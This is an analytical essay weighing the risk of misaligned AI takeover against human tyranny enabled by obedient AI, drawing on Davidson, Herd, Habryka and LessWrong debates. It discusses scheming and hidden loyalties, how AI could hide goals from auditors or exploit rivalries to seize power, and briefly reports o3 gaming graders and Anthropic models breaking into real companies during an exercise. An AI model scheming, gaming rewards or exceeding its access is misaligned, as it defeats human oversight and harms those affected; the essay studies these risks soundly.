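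A dictator can't do much with an AI that ignores his orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a possible dilemma based on this fact. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people and could overpower humanity if it tried. Such an AI will probably try if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, the people giving the orders gain that power instead, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human deserves so much trust.

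They conclude that how much the two dangers trade off depends on circumstances. In principle, developers could align AI in ways that don't help people misuse it. But many current techniques plausibly do, because they make a model follow its user's instructions more faithfully.

The important question is how much danger shifts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have a 60% chance of achieving intent alignment. If they succeed, there is a 2% chance that AI takes control and ruins the future, and a 10% chance that a tyrant does. If they fail, the chances are 40% for AI and 5% for a tyrant. Tyranny remains possible after a failure because a flawed AI may still obey well enough to run a police state. Now suppose better research raises the chance of success to 80%.

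| Chance that alignment succeeds | AI failure | Tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 40% = 17.2% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8% | 25.2% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9% | 18.6% |

The totals assume that only one of the two disasters can happen. Tyranny becomes slightly more likely, but the total falls by about a quarter. Each extra percentage point of alignment success removes 0.38 points of AI risk and adds 0.05 points of tyranny risk. At these rates, a tyranny would have to be nearly eight times as bad as an AI takeover before alignment research did more harm than good. On the illustrative scale from the first section, even a ruler who tormented billions caused only twice as much loss as a paperclip universe.

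This result depends on the 10% and the 5% staying fixed while alignment improves, which might not happen. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI by making AI easier to sell. His example is training a model to give answers that people rate highly. This made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race to build superintelligence. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines end up using it.

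If faster progress left governments less time to prepare, the risk of tyranny in the worlds where alignment succeeds might rise from 10% to 20%. The overall risk of tyranny would then be 17%, and the total would be 26.6%, slightly worse than before the research improved. Nobody knows whether the effect is anywhere near this large. It was probably larger for the technique behind ChatGPT than it is for alignment research today, because many other things now drive the race. Nielsen accepts that keeping control of AI may well be desirable, but he objects to people treating it as the whole problem.

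Developers could avoid much of the trade-off by building AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, doubts that they will. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he predicts that developers will first build AI that takes orders instead, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. He adds that obedience may be easier to achieve and that it lets developers correct mistakes as they go.

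### What makes both risks worse

Davidson and colleagues describe the two takeovers as parallel chains of events. In both, people first develop superhuman AI. Then either the AI is misaligned and wants power, or a small group controls it. Finally, the AI seizes power for itself or for the group. Anything that makes this last step easier therefore raises both risks.

The two risks rise together most clearly when militaries put AI in charge of weapons. A robot army that could overthrow a government on a general's orders could also do so for an AI that had gained control of it. If the army buys every system from one company, a single compromised model might be enough for either kind of takeover.

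Weak security around the models has a similar effect. Someone who can secretly alter a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could make the model loyal to them or stop it from refusing harmful requests. An AI with the same access could give its successors its own goals. Secrecy hides both problems from outsiders, and a legislature that doesn't know what a company's AI can do will not prepare for an ambitious executive or a misaligned system.

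Races encourage all of this, because a company or country that fears losing will test less and deploy sooner. The possibility of tyranny also makes races more intense. If the winner could dominate everyone else, competitors have far more to gain or lose than in an ordinary commercial contest. Credible protection against coups might therefore slow the race a little and give developers more time for alignment.

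A coup attempt could cause an AI takeover. The plotter would have to train AI to hide its aims and pass inspections, put it in control of weapons, and follow plans that he might not fully understand. He couldn't have many people monitor the AI, because most would oppose the coup. A misaligned AI could also start the process by offering ambitious people help against their rivals and gaining influence with each bargain, as Spanish conquerors in the Americas exploited conflicts between local powers.

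One reader of the coup report suggested that anyone who put the risk of AI takeover above 10% might still prefer a human takeover, if it destroyed only a tenth of the future's value and ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely. The main reply was that a successful coup is evidence that alignment is going well, because the AI handed power back to the person who gave the orders. On this view, the coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody seized power.

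In the invented example, six of the eight percentage points of probability assigned to tyranny come from worlds in which alignment succeeds, so learning that a tyrant had taken over would raise the probability of success from 60% to 75%. The AI takeover that he might have prevented would then have had a probability of about 12% rather than 17%. That is barely more than the tenth of the future that would be lost under his rule, even on a very generous view of it.

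The two risks could also rise together. A country careless enough to allow a coup has probably neglected alignment too, and a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler as a front while he was useful. The race between countries might also continue after the coup. If so, the coup would have done less to prevent an AI takeover than its defenders hope, and the country would also have a dictator.

### Searching for planted and accidental goals

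Suppose an AI that designs military software has a secret goal of weakening the army's controls. An executive may have trained it to have this goal, or it may have acquired the goal by accident during training. Either way, it would behave well during tests and wait for a chance to act. Davidson and colleagues see a close analogy between hidden loyalties and scheming, in which an AI conceals goals that nobody gave it on purpose.

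Many of the same checks could therefore catch both. Access to training data exposed the planted loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's small models. It also made the difference between success and failure in an exercise, cited by Davidson and colleagues, in which teams of auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. The researchers who ran the exercise were concerned with accidental goals, but Davidson and colleagues think the method applies even more directly to planted ones.

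A company could also split a model's development among teams, with one writing the rules the model should follow, another turning them into training data, and a third running the training. This would make it much harder for someone on only one team to plant a loyalty in the model. When training ended, the company could compute a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies of it in several places, so that it could detect any later change to the weights.

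These precautions would also obstruct an AI researcher that wanted to pass on its own goals, if the reviewers were independent of it. If copies of the same AI did all three teams' work, dividing it would achieve very little. Davidson and colleagues therefore want separate human teams to control the stages even after AI can do all the research.

Planting a loyalty probably leaves a trail of unusual data or code, whereas an accidental goal may come from ordinary data that looks harmless. Finding an accidental goal may therefore depend more on studying the model's behavior and internal workings. A company's leaders usually want auditors to find such a goal, but a chief executive who planted a loyalty will want them to fail. Auditors' independence from management therefore matters much more when they are looking for a planted loyalty.

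### Could the cure for one disaster bring on the other?

Caplan has warned for almost two decades that people may build a tyranny while trying to prevent some other catastrophe. In a 2008 post on the economics site Econlib, he imagined exaggerated fears of doomsday being used to justify a world government, which would then turn totalitarian. He told those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

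His reason is that rival countries weaken a totalitarian state. As he explained on Econlib (2005), such a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders produces loyal successors. Contact with freer countries shows those successors what they are missing, but a regime that cuts off contact falls behind its rivals. A world government could shut out other ideas without falling behind, because it would have no rivals.

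If Caplan's estimates of 0.1% and 25% are right, a world government would have to remove roughly 25 percentage points of equally bad risk to be worth having. In the invented example, eliminating the risk of AI failure would remove only 17.2 points. But Caplan's figures are guesses about a thousand years, and in 2008 nuclear war was the only listed catastrophe that gave him pause. Someone who takes misaligned AI more seriously will be more willing to accept some risk of tyranny to avoid it.

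Limiting dangerous AI also doesn't require a world government at first. International inspectors have checked nuclear sites for decades without one, and inspectors could check large data centres too. This would get harder over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 140 in six years. Inspectors would then have to watch many small buildings, and the inspections would start to resemble the surveillance Caplan fears.

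### Should many people have the strongest AI, or only a few?

Herd thinks that spreading AI widely leads to the same outcome. He imagines a world in which many people own obedient AI that can improve itself and invent new weapons. Any owner could tell the AI to hide, build robot factories and attack once it was strong enough. Everyone would be safer if nobody did this, but each owner would have reason to fear that another would do it first. Decent owners would hesitate longest, so someone vicious would probably end up controlling the future.

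A reader of the 2024 essay saw a tension in this argument, because if the first attack wins so easily, the first responsible group to build such AI could easily stop everyone else from building it. Herd agreed that the same abilities would allow both, but thought that stopping everyone could be bloody and that good people might delay until someone worse acted.

In a 2026 debate, Herd added that defenders would have to win in every kind of conflict, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The only dependable protection would be to watch every factory and computer that could produce a superweapon. Whoever ran that system would have the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent. Herd prefers a few controllers to very many for this reason and because he expects secure power to improve most rulers.

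His opponent, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer called cousin_it, replied that defences improve as well. Someone else's AI can find a cure for a virus made in a basement, police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a government's AI can stop a hacker's. Threatening the whole world gets harder as technology advances. Ordinary people would use their weaker AI for self-reliance and small acts of resistance, which cousin_it considers good for a society. cousin_it also argued that spreading power to the people it affects has usually worked out well, citing India, where famines that killed millions under British rule ended after independence.

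The reply is most convincing for hacking, where defenders with better AI can find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. Davidson and colleagues recommend doing this in critical systems before companies release powerful hacking tools widely. The reply is least convincing for disease. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccines reached the public that December. AI could shorten that delay, but a new virus might be much deadlier, and someone would still have to make and deliver billions of doses. Herd would be right about the danger if there were even one weapon that defenders couldn't stop.

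Guardrails on a widely available model offer limited protection. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen still doesn't favour concentrating power in AI companies. He wants people to strengthen governments, public institutions and defensive technology outside them. He also gives the best argument against his own pessimism. People in 5000 BCE would probably have expected ruin if they had known how much destructive power individuals would one day have, but laws and institutions improved instead. Nielsen worries that AI may leave too little time for them to improve again.

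The debaters disagreed less than their positions suggest. Both would prefer to delay building such AI, or to build AI with good values of its own. Herd also supports wide access to weaker models up to the point where they threaten humanity's survival, so the dispute is about systems beyond that point.

Even for those systems, there are options between giving access to a few people and giving it to the public. Davidson and colleagues would ideally share strong planning and reasoning abilities with the public. If that is too dangerous, they would still give access to many people within the AI projects, their auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. Terrorists would then have no access, and neither the president nor the chief executive would have sole access.

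### Measures that help with both, and measures that don't

The table gives the likely direction of each effect. Nobody has measured their sizes.

| Measure | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits for hidden goals, with access to training data | Lower | Lower |
| Security that even senior executives can't bypass | Lower | Lower |
| Separate human teams for each stage of development | Lower | Lower |
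| Public reporting of AI abilities and computing use | Lower, in most cases | Lower |
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | Lower | Lower, unless every system obeys the same ruler |
| Training AI to obey its operator | Lower | Higher |
| Training AI to refuse illegitimate orders | Higher if its judgment is bad | Lower |
| Merging the leading AI projects into one | Lower if it ends a race | Higher |
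| Giving everyone the strongest models | Higher | Lower at first, but higher if it leads to total surveillance |
| Watching all computing and manufacturing worldwide | Lower | Higher |

Public reporting involves a small trade-off. Someone who trusts one company to win the race and solve alignment might want it to work in secret, so that rivals can't catch up. But the public would then have to decide whether to trust a company it couldn't inspect.

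Merging projects is the hardest case because it could remove a major cause of both risks. A single national project would end the race between domestic companies and might be better protected against theft. But nobody outside the project would have enough expertise to audit its AI, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues advise against a single project unless other risks make it necessary, and want any plan for one to include protections against a coup.

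Leaders could remove many of these protections, including the ones that lower both risks. Davidson and colleagues still expect them to help, because many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance came along. Other powerful people also have a reason to defend the protections, since none of them can be sure of being the one to seize power. A misaligned AI may also act only if it gets an easy chance, but it has no comparable reason to want the protections kept, and it could benefit if a leader removed them.

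## Who would do worse with the world, a human who seized it or an AI that did?

If the protections against both human and AI takeover fail, Davidson leans towards hoping that an AI wins. In his Forethought essay, he argues from how people and AI systems get their characters, then considers what kind of agent would seize power and what it would do next. He also has a serious doubt about his own starting point.

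### Davidson's argument

For most of human evolution, people who got away with selfishness and cruelty often left more descendants, and we inherited their instincts. Upbringing corrects some of this, but parents can't see a child's thoughts or watch everything she does, and adults still benefit from many kinds of selfishness that others rarely notice. Developers have much more control over an AI. They choose what it learns from, record what it does, and can reward it for kindness far more often than any person is rewarded for it. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were already humbler, kinder and more cooperative than people usually are. He added that these traits wouldn't stop them from seeking power, because an AI that cares about human welfare could want power in order to promote it.

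The comparison should be between the humans and AIs that would take over the world, not between average ones. Most of either kind never would, and those that would are probably worse than the rest. A takeover by an AI means that at least some of its safety training failed, while a takeover by a human suggests the dark triad traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

A human and an AI might also be bad in different ways. Some people enjoy hurting others, and many want revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no reason to be cruel or vengeful, and developers will try not to reward such motives.

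Davidson also expects an AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, which he calls "a very big deal". A ruler of the world might have to deal with threats from other powerful civilisations, or with a technology so dangerous that merely discovering it would ruin everyone. An AI able to seize power would be extremely clever at handling such dangers. But Davidson concedes that a human who followed AI advice could handle them equally well. This removes most of the advantage, since a human who had just conquered the world with AI would have that advice on hand. Competence also makes the outcome worse if the goal is bad, since an AI that succeeded in turning galaxies into paperclips would be worse than one that failed.

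Davidson is unsure where an AI's kindness would come from. Developers are running out of internet text, so future systems may learn mostly from tasks such as games, programming and AI research, with software scoring the results. He lists drives this might produce, including a need for constant progress, a dislike of doing more than the task requires, and unease when work seems to be running late. An AI with these drives might use the future for almost nothing of value. But Davidson expects training to still include some lessons in kindness, so he thinks such an AI would waste much of the future and create a lot of value with the rest.

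He thinks the balance will vary by industry. AI that works in counselling or education will get plenty of training in how to treat people, while AI that works in logistics may get very little. He suggests training an AI programmer in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them as well as whether its code works.

Later events have made the doubt look more serious. The tests on OpenAI's o3 found that its tendency to do whatever the grader would reward grew stronger late in training, and Anthropic's models broke into real companies because they were so focused on finishing the exercise.

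### How much does a seizure of power reveal?

Davidson illustrates the selection effect with a graph, and some invented numbers make it easier to follow. Each possible ruler gets a score for how well they would use the world. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. AI scores average 1, because of the kinder training, but have a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about what an AI will value. Only agents that score below −1 seize power.

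About 16% of humans and 25% of AIs fall below that line. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average score of everyone below a threshold t is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t − μ)/σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. For humans, z is −1 and the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.5, so the average human usurper scores −1.5. For AIs, z is −0.67 and the ratio is about 1.27, so the average AI usurper scores 1 − 3 × 1.27, or −2.8. The average AI is one point better than the average human, but the average AI usurper is 1.3 points worse than the average human usurper, because the wider curve has more of its area far below the line.

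This exaggerates the gap, since an AI that doesn't care about anything worthwhile can't do much worse than leave the universe empty. If an empty universe scores −2 and any lower AI score is raised to −2, the average AI usurper scores −1.8. Human scores below −2 stay as they are, since a cruel human could make the universe worse than empty. The average human usurper still scores higher, but only by 0.3.

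Davidson then argues that his own dividing line is in the wrong place, because whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects other people's rights and the law, and only partly on its plans for the world. An agent that cares only about results has a reason to take over even if the results it wants are good. As he puts it, "All consequentialists want to take over!" Developers try to give an AI good values and make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Some researchers think corrigibility is an unnatural trait for a capable agent, so training could teach an AI good values but fail to make it corrigible. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI isn't corrigible but only moderate evidence that its values are bad.

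The same invented numbers can show how much this matters. If each agent also has a separate score for cooperativeness, and the least cooperative 16% of humans and 25% of AIs seize power, the result depends on the correlation between cooperativeness and good values.

| Correlation between cooperativeness and good values | Average human usurper | Average AI usurper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original example) | −1.5 | −2.8 |
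| 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 0.44 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 |

Below a correlation of about 0.44, the AI again does better. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, and it may differ between humans and AIs. If it were 0.6 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, the human usurper would average −0.9 and the AI −0.1.

There is some reason to expect a high correlation between seizing power and having bad values in humans. MacAskill has said that becoming a global dictator selects for Machiavellianism and sadism. A commenter on *How to make the future better* agreed that this was true in the past but thought AI could change it. Someone who takes over with AI may need less skill at dominating people and more technical foresight, and it isn't obvious that such a person would have worse values than average.

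Ruthlessness is also different from sadism, as a commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* pointed out. Baseball players have to run to get on base, but those who love running don't have much of an edge, because time spent running is time not spent batting. Similarly, someone seeking power may have to hurt rivals, but a person who enjoys it will waste effort on it, get a bad reputation and struggle to keep allies. Another commenter replied that people who love an activity practise it more and get better at it. The first commenter accepted that sadists may seek power as an outlet for their sadism, which would make them more common among the powerful even if they are no better at gaining power.

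Security also affects who ends up in control. One of Davidson's readers imagined a company that secures its model weights so poorly that the strongest AI ends up with whoever is willing and able to steal it. That reader thought the typical outcome would be worse than an AI takeover. With good security, the people in control would be a much more ordinary group, while any AI that took over would still have to be one that schemes against people.

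### Does good behaviour show good values?

Many objections on LessWrong to the Forethought essay disputed the claim that AI starts out nicer. One reader argued that a clever enough AI will behave well in training whatever it wants, because it would otherwise lose reward or its chance of power. This reader therefore expected any AI capable of taking over to have close to random goals. If so, the AI curve in the example above should not have had an average of 1, and news of a takeover would barely change our estimate of the AI's values, which were probably bad all along.

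Another reader thought that Claude's kindness was a role. He compared Claude to an alien who lands on Earth, learns the language, and realises that people will kill it if it isn't nice. Someone asked whether Claude would then turn nasty if researchers fooled it into thinking it ruled the world, and whether there was any evidence of this. If a character stays kind in every situation, it is hard to say what the role is hiding. The reader conceded that the Claude of the time would probably stay nice, but he was worried about a later, far more capable system that really did rule the world.

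A test with a fake takeover would be useful, but a system smart enough to seize power is also more likely to notice that the takeover is fake, so the versions we can safely fool matter least.

Davidson's low opinion of people also drew objections. One reader pointed to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often offer half, which suggests that evolution produced more than selfishness. This reader expected AI agents to behave much like people once they faced the same temptations. Another reader collected studies of language models playing similar games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over several generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up all defecting.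 These are old models and, as the reader noted, they had nothing to win or lose, so their results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave with the whole world at stake.

Davidson also doubts that an AI would have alien goals. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI both learn, so an AI will probably care about things people can recognise. A critic answered that trained systems routinely learn goals their makers didn't intend, such as spotting the rulers in medical photographs instead of the tumours. But a ruler is a human concept. As another reader observed, the example shows that an AI may care about the wrong thing, which is consistent with Davidson's claim that we could say what that thing was. Attempts to explain the parts inside a model in plain language provide better evidence against him. When researchers replace a part with something that does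 what the explanation describes, the model often stops working properly, so its concepts may not be as close to ours as they look.

Even if Davidson is right about this, it helps his case less than he suggests, because an AI could pursue a recognisable goal and still produce a worthless universe, such as one full of satisfied replies from customers.

### Would the AI be more likely to kill everyone?

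Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many goals an AI might have would lead to human extinction as a side effect. One reader thought this showed that the human would do less harm. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Conquerors have usually treated some people well because they needed their help, and even Hitler had to protect his inner circle. This reader found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of people if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred. Most tyrants are indifferent to their victims rather than intent on killing them, but an AI that wants paperclips would be indifferent too.

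The first reader answered that nearly everything people want, beyond food and safety, involves other people. A tyrant may want to be loved or feared, and he needs people around him for either. The reply was that AI companions could be funnier, more attractive and more loyal than humans, so an uncaring dictator might prefer them. It's hard to know who is right, but the need for company gives a human ruler a reason to keep some people alive that an AI might lack. That reason guarantees very little, because a few thousand admirers would satisfy the need.

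An AI takeover might also leave survivors. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an AI could keep people alive as digital copies using perhaps a trillionth of its resources, so even very slight concern for them might be enough. That concern might not protect them if a month's delay would lose the AI more than one part in a million of what it wanted. Many people could then die as its factories spread.

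### Takeovers come from different worlds

Evhub points out that hard alignment makes an AI takeover both more likely and worse. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, an AI takeover has a 2% chance of happening and would preserve 60% of the future's value. If it is hard, the chance is 40% and only 5% survives. In a thousand such worlds, 10 takeovers would happen where alignment is easy and 200 where it is hard, so the average takeover would preserve less than 8% of the value. A simple average of 60% and 5% would give about a third, because it ignores how much more often takeovers happen when alignment is hard.

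Human takeovers, by contrast, are more likely where alignment is easy, since a usurper needs AI that obeys him. If a human usurper would preserve 30% of the value in both kinds of world, he would do worse than an AI where alignment is easy, but still far better than the typical AI that actually takes over. Davidson and his critics could therefore both be right, since Davidson describes the worlds where alignment is easy and evhub describes the worlds where most AI takeovers happen. Evhub thought Davidson's view would hold if developers kept to the training methods used for early chatbots, but expected it to fail as they relied more on rewarding results, which they now do.

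Someone deciding whether to work on alignment needs another comparison. One more researcher can change whether alignment succeeds only if the outcome is close, so one reader proposed comparing a world where alignment barely fails with one where it barely succeeds. A nearly aligned AI would probably keep some human values, so less is at stake between these two worlds than between the average failure and the average success. The same reader noted that alignment work might also improve the values of AIs that take over anyway.

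This reassures only people who think a near miss is better than a complete miss. It usually is if the worst possible outcome is an empty universe, but not necessarily if the outcome could include suffering.

### The worst outcomes

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of history's greatest catastrophes. With advanced AI, such people could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus suggests that fanaticism may be more dangerous than sadism. A fanatic may think it is right to make wrongdoers suffer terribly, and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers.

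This wish is not rare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. It counted those who (1) thought that if there were no hell, humans should create one to torment the wicked forever, (2) chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should be in unbearable pain, and (3) said that at least 1% of humanity, or around 80 million people alive today, deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. It is easy to agree with a sentence in a survey, and many of these people might recoil if they had the power to create such a hell. But the paper concludes that the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from misaligned AI. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant thought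 that people who simply want to conquer are less dangerous, because they have no reason to torment anyone forever.

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) argues the other side. CEV is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. Habryka would rather have a future built on a dictator's considered wishes than one that is empty or built on an AI's. He thinks rulers are selected mainly for competence, and that even great hatred doesn't grow with the resources a ruler controls. A man who hates Bob could have Bob tortured forever, which is horrible, but to outweigh the good in a whole universe he would have to create trillions of new Bobs to torture. Habryka thinks only a fanatic would do that, and that fanatics are too damaged to win and hold power.

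History doesn't fit that last claim very well. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* blames fanaticism for eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and says it drove the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Habryka's commenters also disputed the claim about scale. One described a compulsive hatred that no amount of pain could satisfy, so that once Bob was suffering as much as he could, the only way to continue would be to make more Bobs. Another said that anyone who truly enjoyed cruelty would want endless variety in it, as other people want endless new art. Habryka accepted that such active sadism would be much worse, but thought it extremely rare, with perhaps a 3% chance that Putin has it.

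Other guesses, none based on data, vary widely. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* estimates that between 5% and 50% of people would still value the suffering of others even with perfect knowledge and security. One commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, rising to 10% among those likely to end up ruling everything. Another guessed that fewer than 5% of people would want large-scale suffering.

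A separate reason for hope is that space is large. One of Davidson's readers argued that power-hungry people have terrible plans for those near them but rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might be pretty good, with conditions getting worse closer to the dictator. To use invented numbers, if he torments ten billion people and each one's suffering cancels out the good in a hundred happy lives, a trillion happy lives elsewhere would make up for it, and a single well-settled galaxy could hold far more. Some people reject this arithmetic altogether. One of Habryka's commenters would rather have no future than a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows.

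The hope also depends on the dictator letting other people have the galaxies. Another reader thought that someone who wanted power above all would send out machines to turn all the matter within reach into stores of energy, so that he could live as long as possible. Other people would then exist only in a small bubble around him, at his mercy. Such a future would hold very little good to offset the terror. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, and that their descendants would fill the galaxies in time. This is a fair point about most people, but a ruler who means to live forever may not want heirs.

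An AI could also produce suffering on this scale, most plausibly if its values were nearly right. An AI that wanted paperclips would have no use for people, but one that had learned to want living humans without caring how they feel might keep enormous numbers of them in whatever conditions used the fewest resources. One of Davidson's readers made the same point about dictators, arguing that if a ruler cares whether people exist, it is important that he also wants them to flourish. An alignment effort that almost succeeds could therefore end up worse than one that fails completely. For the same reason, *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the idea that Habryka relies on, raises the possibility that a paperclip universe might contain far less suffering than one built on human values.

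Indifference is a danger with either kind of ruler, since a human or an AI might create workers that suffer because they were useful. Habryka thinks this is unlikely at the highest levels of technology. He argues that the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of growing muscle with no mind, and he expects perfected software to have no use for pain either. A commenter who worried about rulers with no concern for outsiders replied that rulers could go wrong in many other ways, such as through ignorance, curiosity or taste, and that any one of them would be enough.

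Deliberate cruelty is therefore the main difference, and it makes the human more likely to produce the very worst futures. How much that should count depends on how bad those futures are. On the earlier scale, a very good future scores 100 and an empty universe scores 0. Suppose a human usurper has a 10% chance of creating torment on a vast scale and otherwise leaves a future worth 30 on average, while an AI has a 1% chance of doing so and otherwise leaves one worth 5. If the torment scores −100, the expected score is 17 under the human and about 4 under the AI. The AI has the higher expected score only if the torment is worse than about −245.

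If the human's chance of creating torment is 2% instead of 10%, the AI would be the better choice only if the torment were worse than about −2,400. If Davidson is right that an AI usurper would have broadly decent goals, so that its ordinary futures were also worth 30, the AI would be the better choice however mild the torment was.

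## Would secure power improve or corrupt a human ruler?

The 10% chance that a human usurper would create torment on a vast scale was invented for an example, but Seth Herd has made a real guess about a similar outcome. In his 2026 debate with cousin_it about AI that obeys one or a few people, Herd gave the people most likely to gain control of superintelligent AI a 1% to 10% chance of producing a truly horrible future and a 90% to 99% chance of producing a good or very good one. He thinks truly secure power "probably purifies", contrary to the usual view that power corrupts. If he is right, a ruler's character when he takes power matters less than what he becomes over the following centuries.

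### Herd's case for a ruler with nothing to fear

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together throughout history, but he blames the cruelty on the dangers that came with power. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured to death, so he had reason to be ruthless, and his courtiers had reason to flatter him. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals and could get honest advice whenever he asked.

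Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that most historical cruelty had a practical motive. Russian nobles lived off the labour of serfs, peasants whom the law tied to their estates, and freeing them would have made the nobles poor. Some of the worst abuses seem to have come from nobles facing financial ruin. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber, and the United States killed Native Americans to take their land. Herd admits that he learned everything he knows about serfdom by asking two AI models, so the serfdom example deserves less weight than a historian's would.

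He also thinks that under dictatorships, famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, though the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. One Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years, and later killed himself in disgrace. Mao had people kill sparrows, which also ate the insects that damaged crops. An honest adviser could have warned both leaders. But ignorance doesn't explain every famine. Stalin's government kept taking grain from Ukraine in 1932 and 1933 after its own officials had reported that people were starving.

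Kindness would also cost such a ruler almost nothing. A noble who asked less of his serfs became poorer, but someone with robot factories and several galaxies could make everyone on Earth rich and barely notice. He would only need to care slightly more about making people happy than about making them suffer. Herd expects him to keep thinking for decades or centuries, to hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and to ask his AI whether they have a point. The AI would flatter him only if he told it to, and he would remember giving that order. Herd thinks most people would end up wanting others to be free and happy, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

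Herd lists many ways a ruler with secure power could go wrong. Reflection would make a sadist more consistently sadistic. A decent ruler might never accept that AI systems can suffer, and an odd one might want an empty universe for the solitude. Leaders also collect flatterers, stick to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions. Herd concedes that this avoidance will tempt them to order their AI to flatter them. He calls the subject far too uncertain to bet the future on.

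Herd's two ranges add up to 100%, which leaves almost no probability for a dull or wasteful future that lasts forever. He considers such futures unlikely because he finds it hard to imagine anyone choosing one and never changing their mind. He also sets a fairly low standard for a good future, which is that its inhabitants and thoughtful people today would approve of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia would easily meet that standard, even though it might miss out on most of the value the future could have had.

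### cousin_it's case against any overlord

cousin_it doesn't think an AI-assisted ruler would be so new that history has nothing to teach about him. Subjects have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power and answered to fewer people. Leopold II is a useful example for him because the same man was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on the size of the gap in power.

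cousin_it isn't reassured by the fact that an AI-assisted ruler wouldn't need anyone to collect rubber, because the early United States didn't need Native Americans either. A much richer ruler could easily spare some resources for his favourite creatures, but he could create new ones to be those favourites, or keep a few people and discard the rest. Even a ruler who meant well could force his ideology or religion on everyone, for example by subjecting gay people to conversion therapy.

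cousin_it doubts that a wise AI would restrain the ruler, because the ruler would refuse to have one. Leaders have always wanted yes-men, and he cites the US government's demand that Anthropic stop restricting its use of AI. With a machine that agreed with everything he said, a ruler could drift into a world of his own, where other people seemed less important or less real. If several rulers competed, the ones who spent least on ordinary people would probably win.

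Leopold's example doesn't settle whether power corrupts, because he had more power over the Congolese than over the Belgians but also more to gain by abusing them. The Native American example has the same problem, since settlers wanted the land. A better test would be how the powerful treat people they neither need nor profit from. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that modern states keep welfare recipients and criminals alive without needing them. That is some evidence of ordinary decency, but these people also have relatives and sympathisers who vote, and cousin_it's overlord would not face elections.

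A reader of Herd's essay objected that it amounts to claiming that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that a motive such as profit or lust doesn't excuse cruelty, because decent people resist the same temptations. Herd replied that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could outproduce everyone else. This is a good reply for greed, but a weaker one for lust and the enjoyment of dominance, which a ruler can satisfy only through other people or convincing substitutes for them.

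### Would the ruler ever ask to become better?

The most detailed reply to Herd came from a commenter on the debate, who thought comfort would make the ruler complacent. People often improve morally because something in their lives hurts, and many start the hard work of changing themselves only when entertainment and shopping no longer distract them. Superintelligent AI could supply much better distractions. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and who faces difficulties and matures only if he asks to. He probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself, and it isn't obvious that an adult with unlimited power would do much better.

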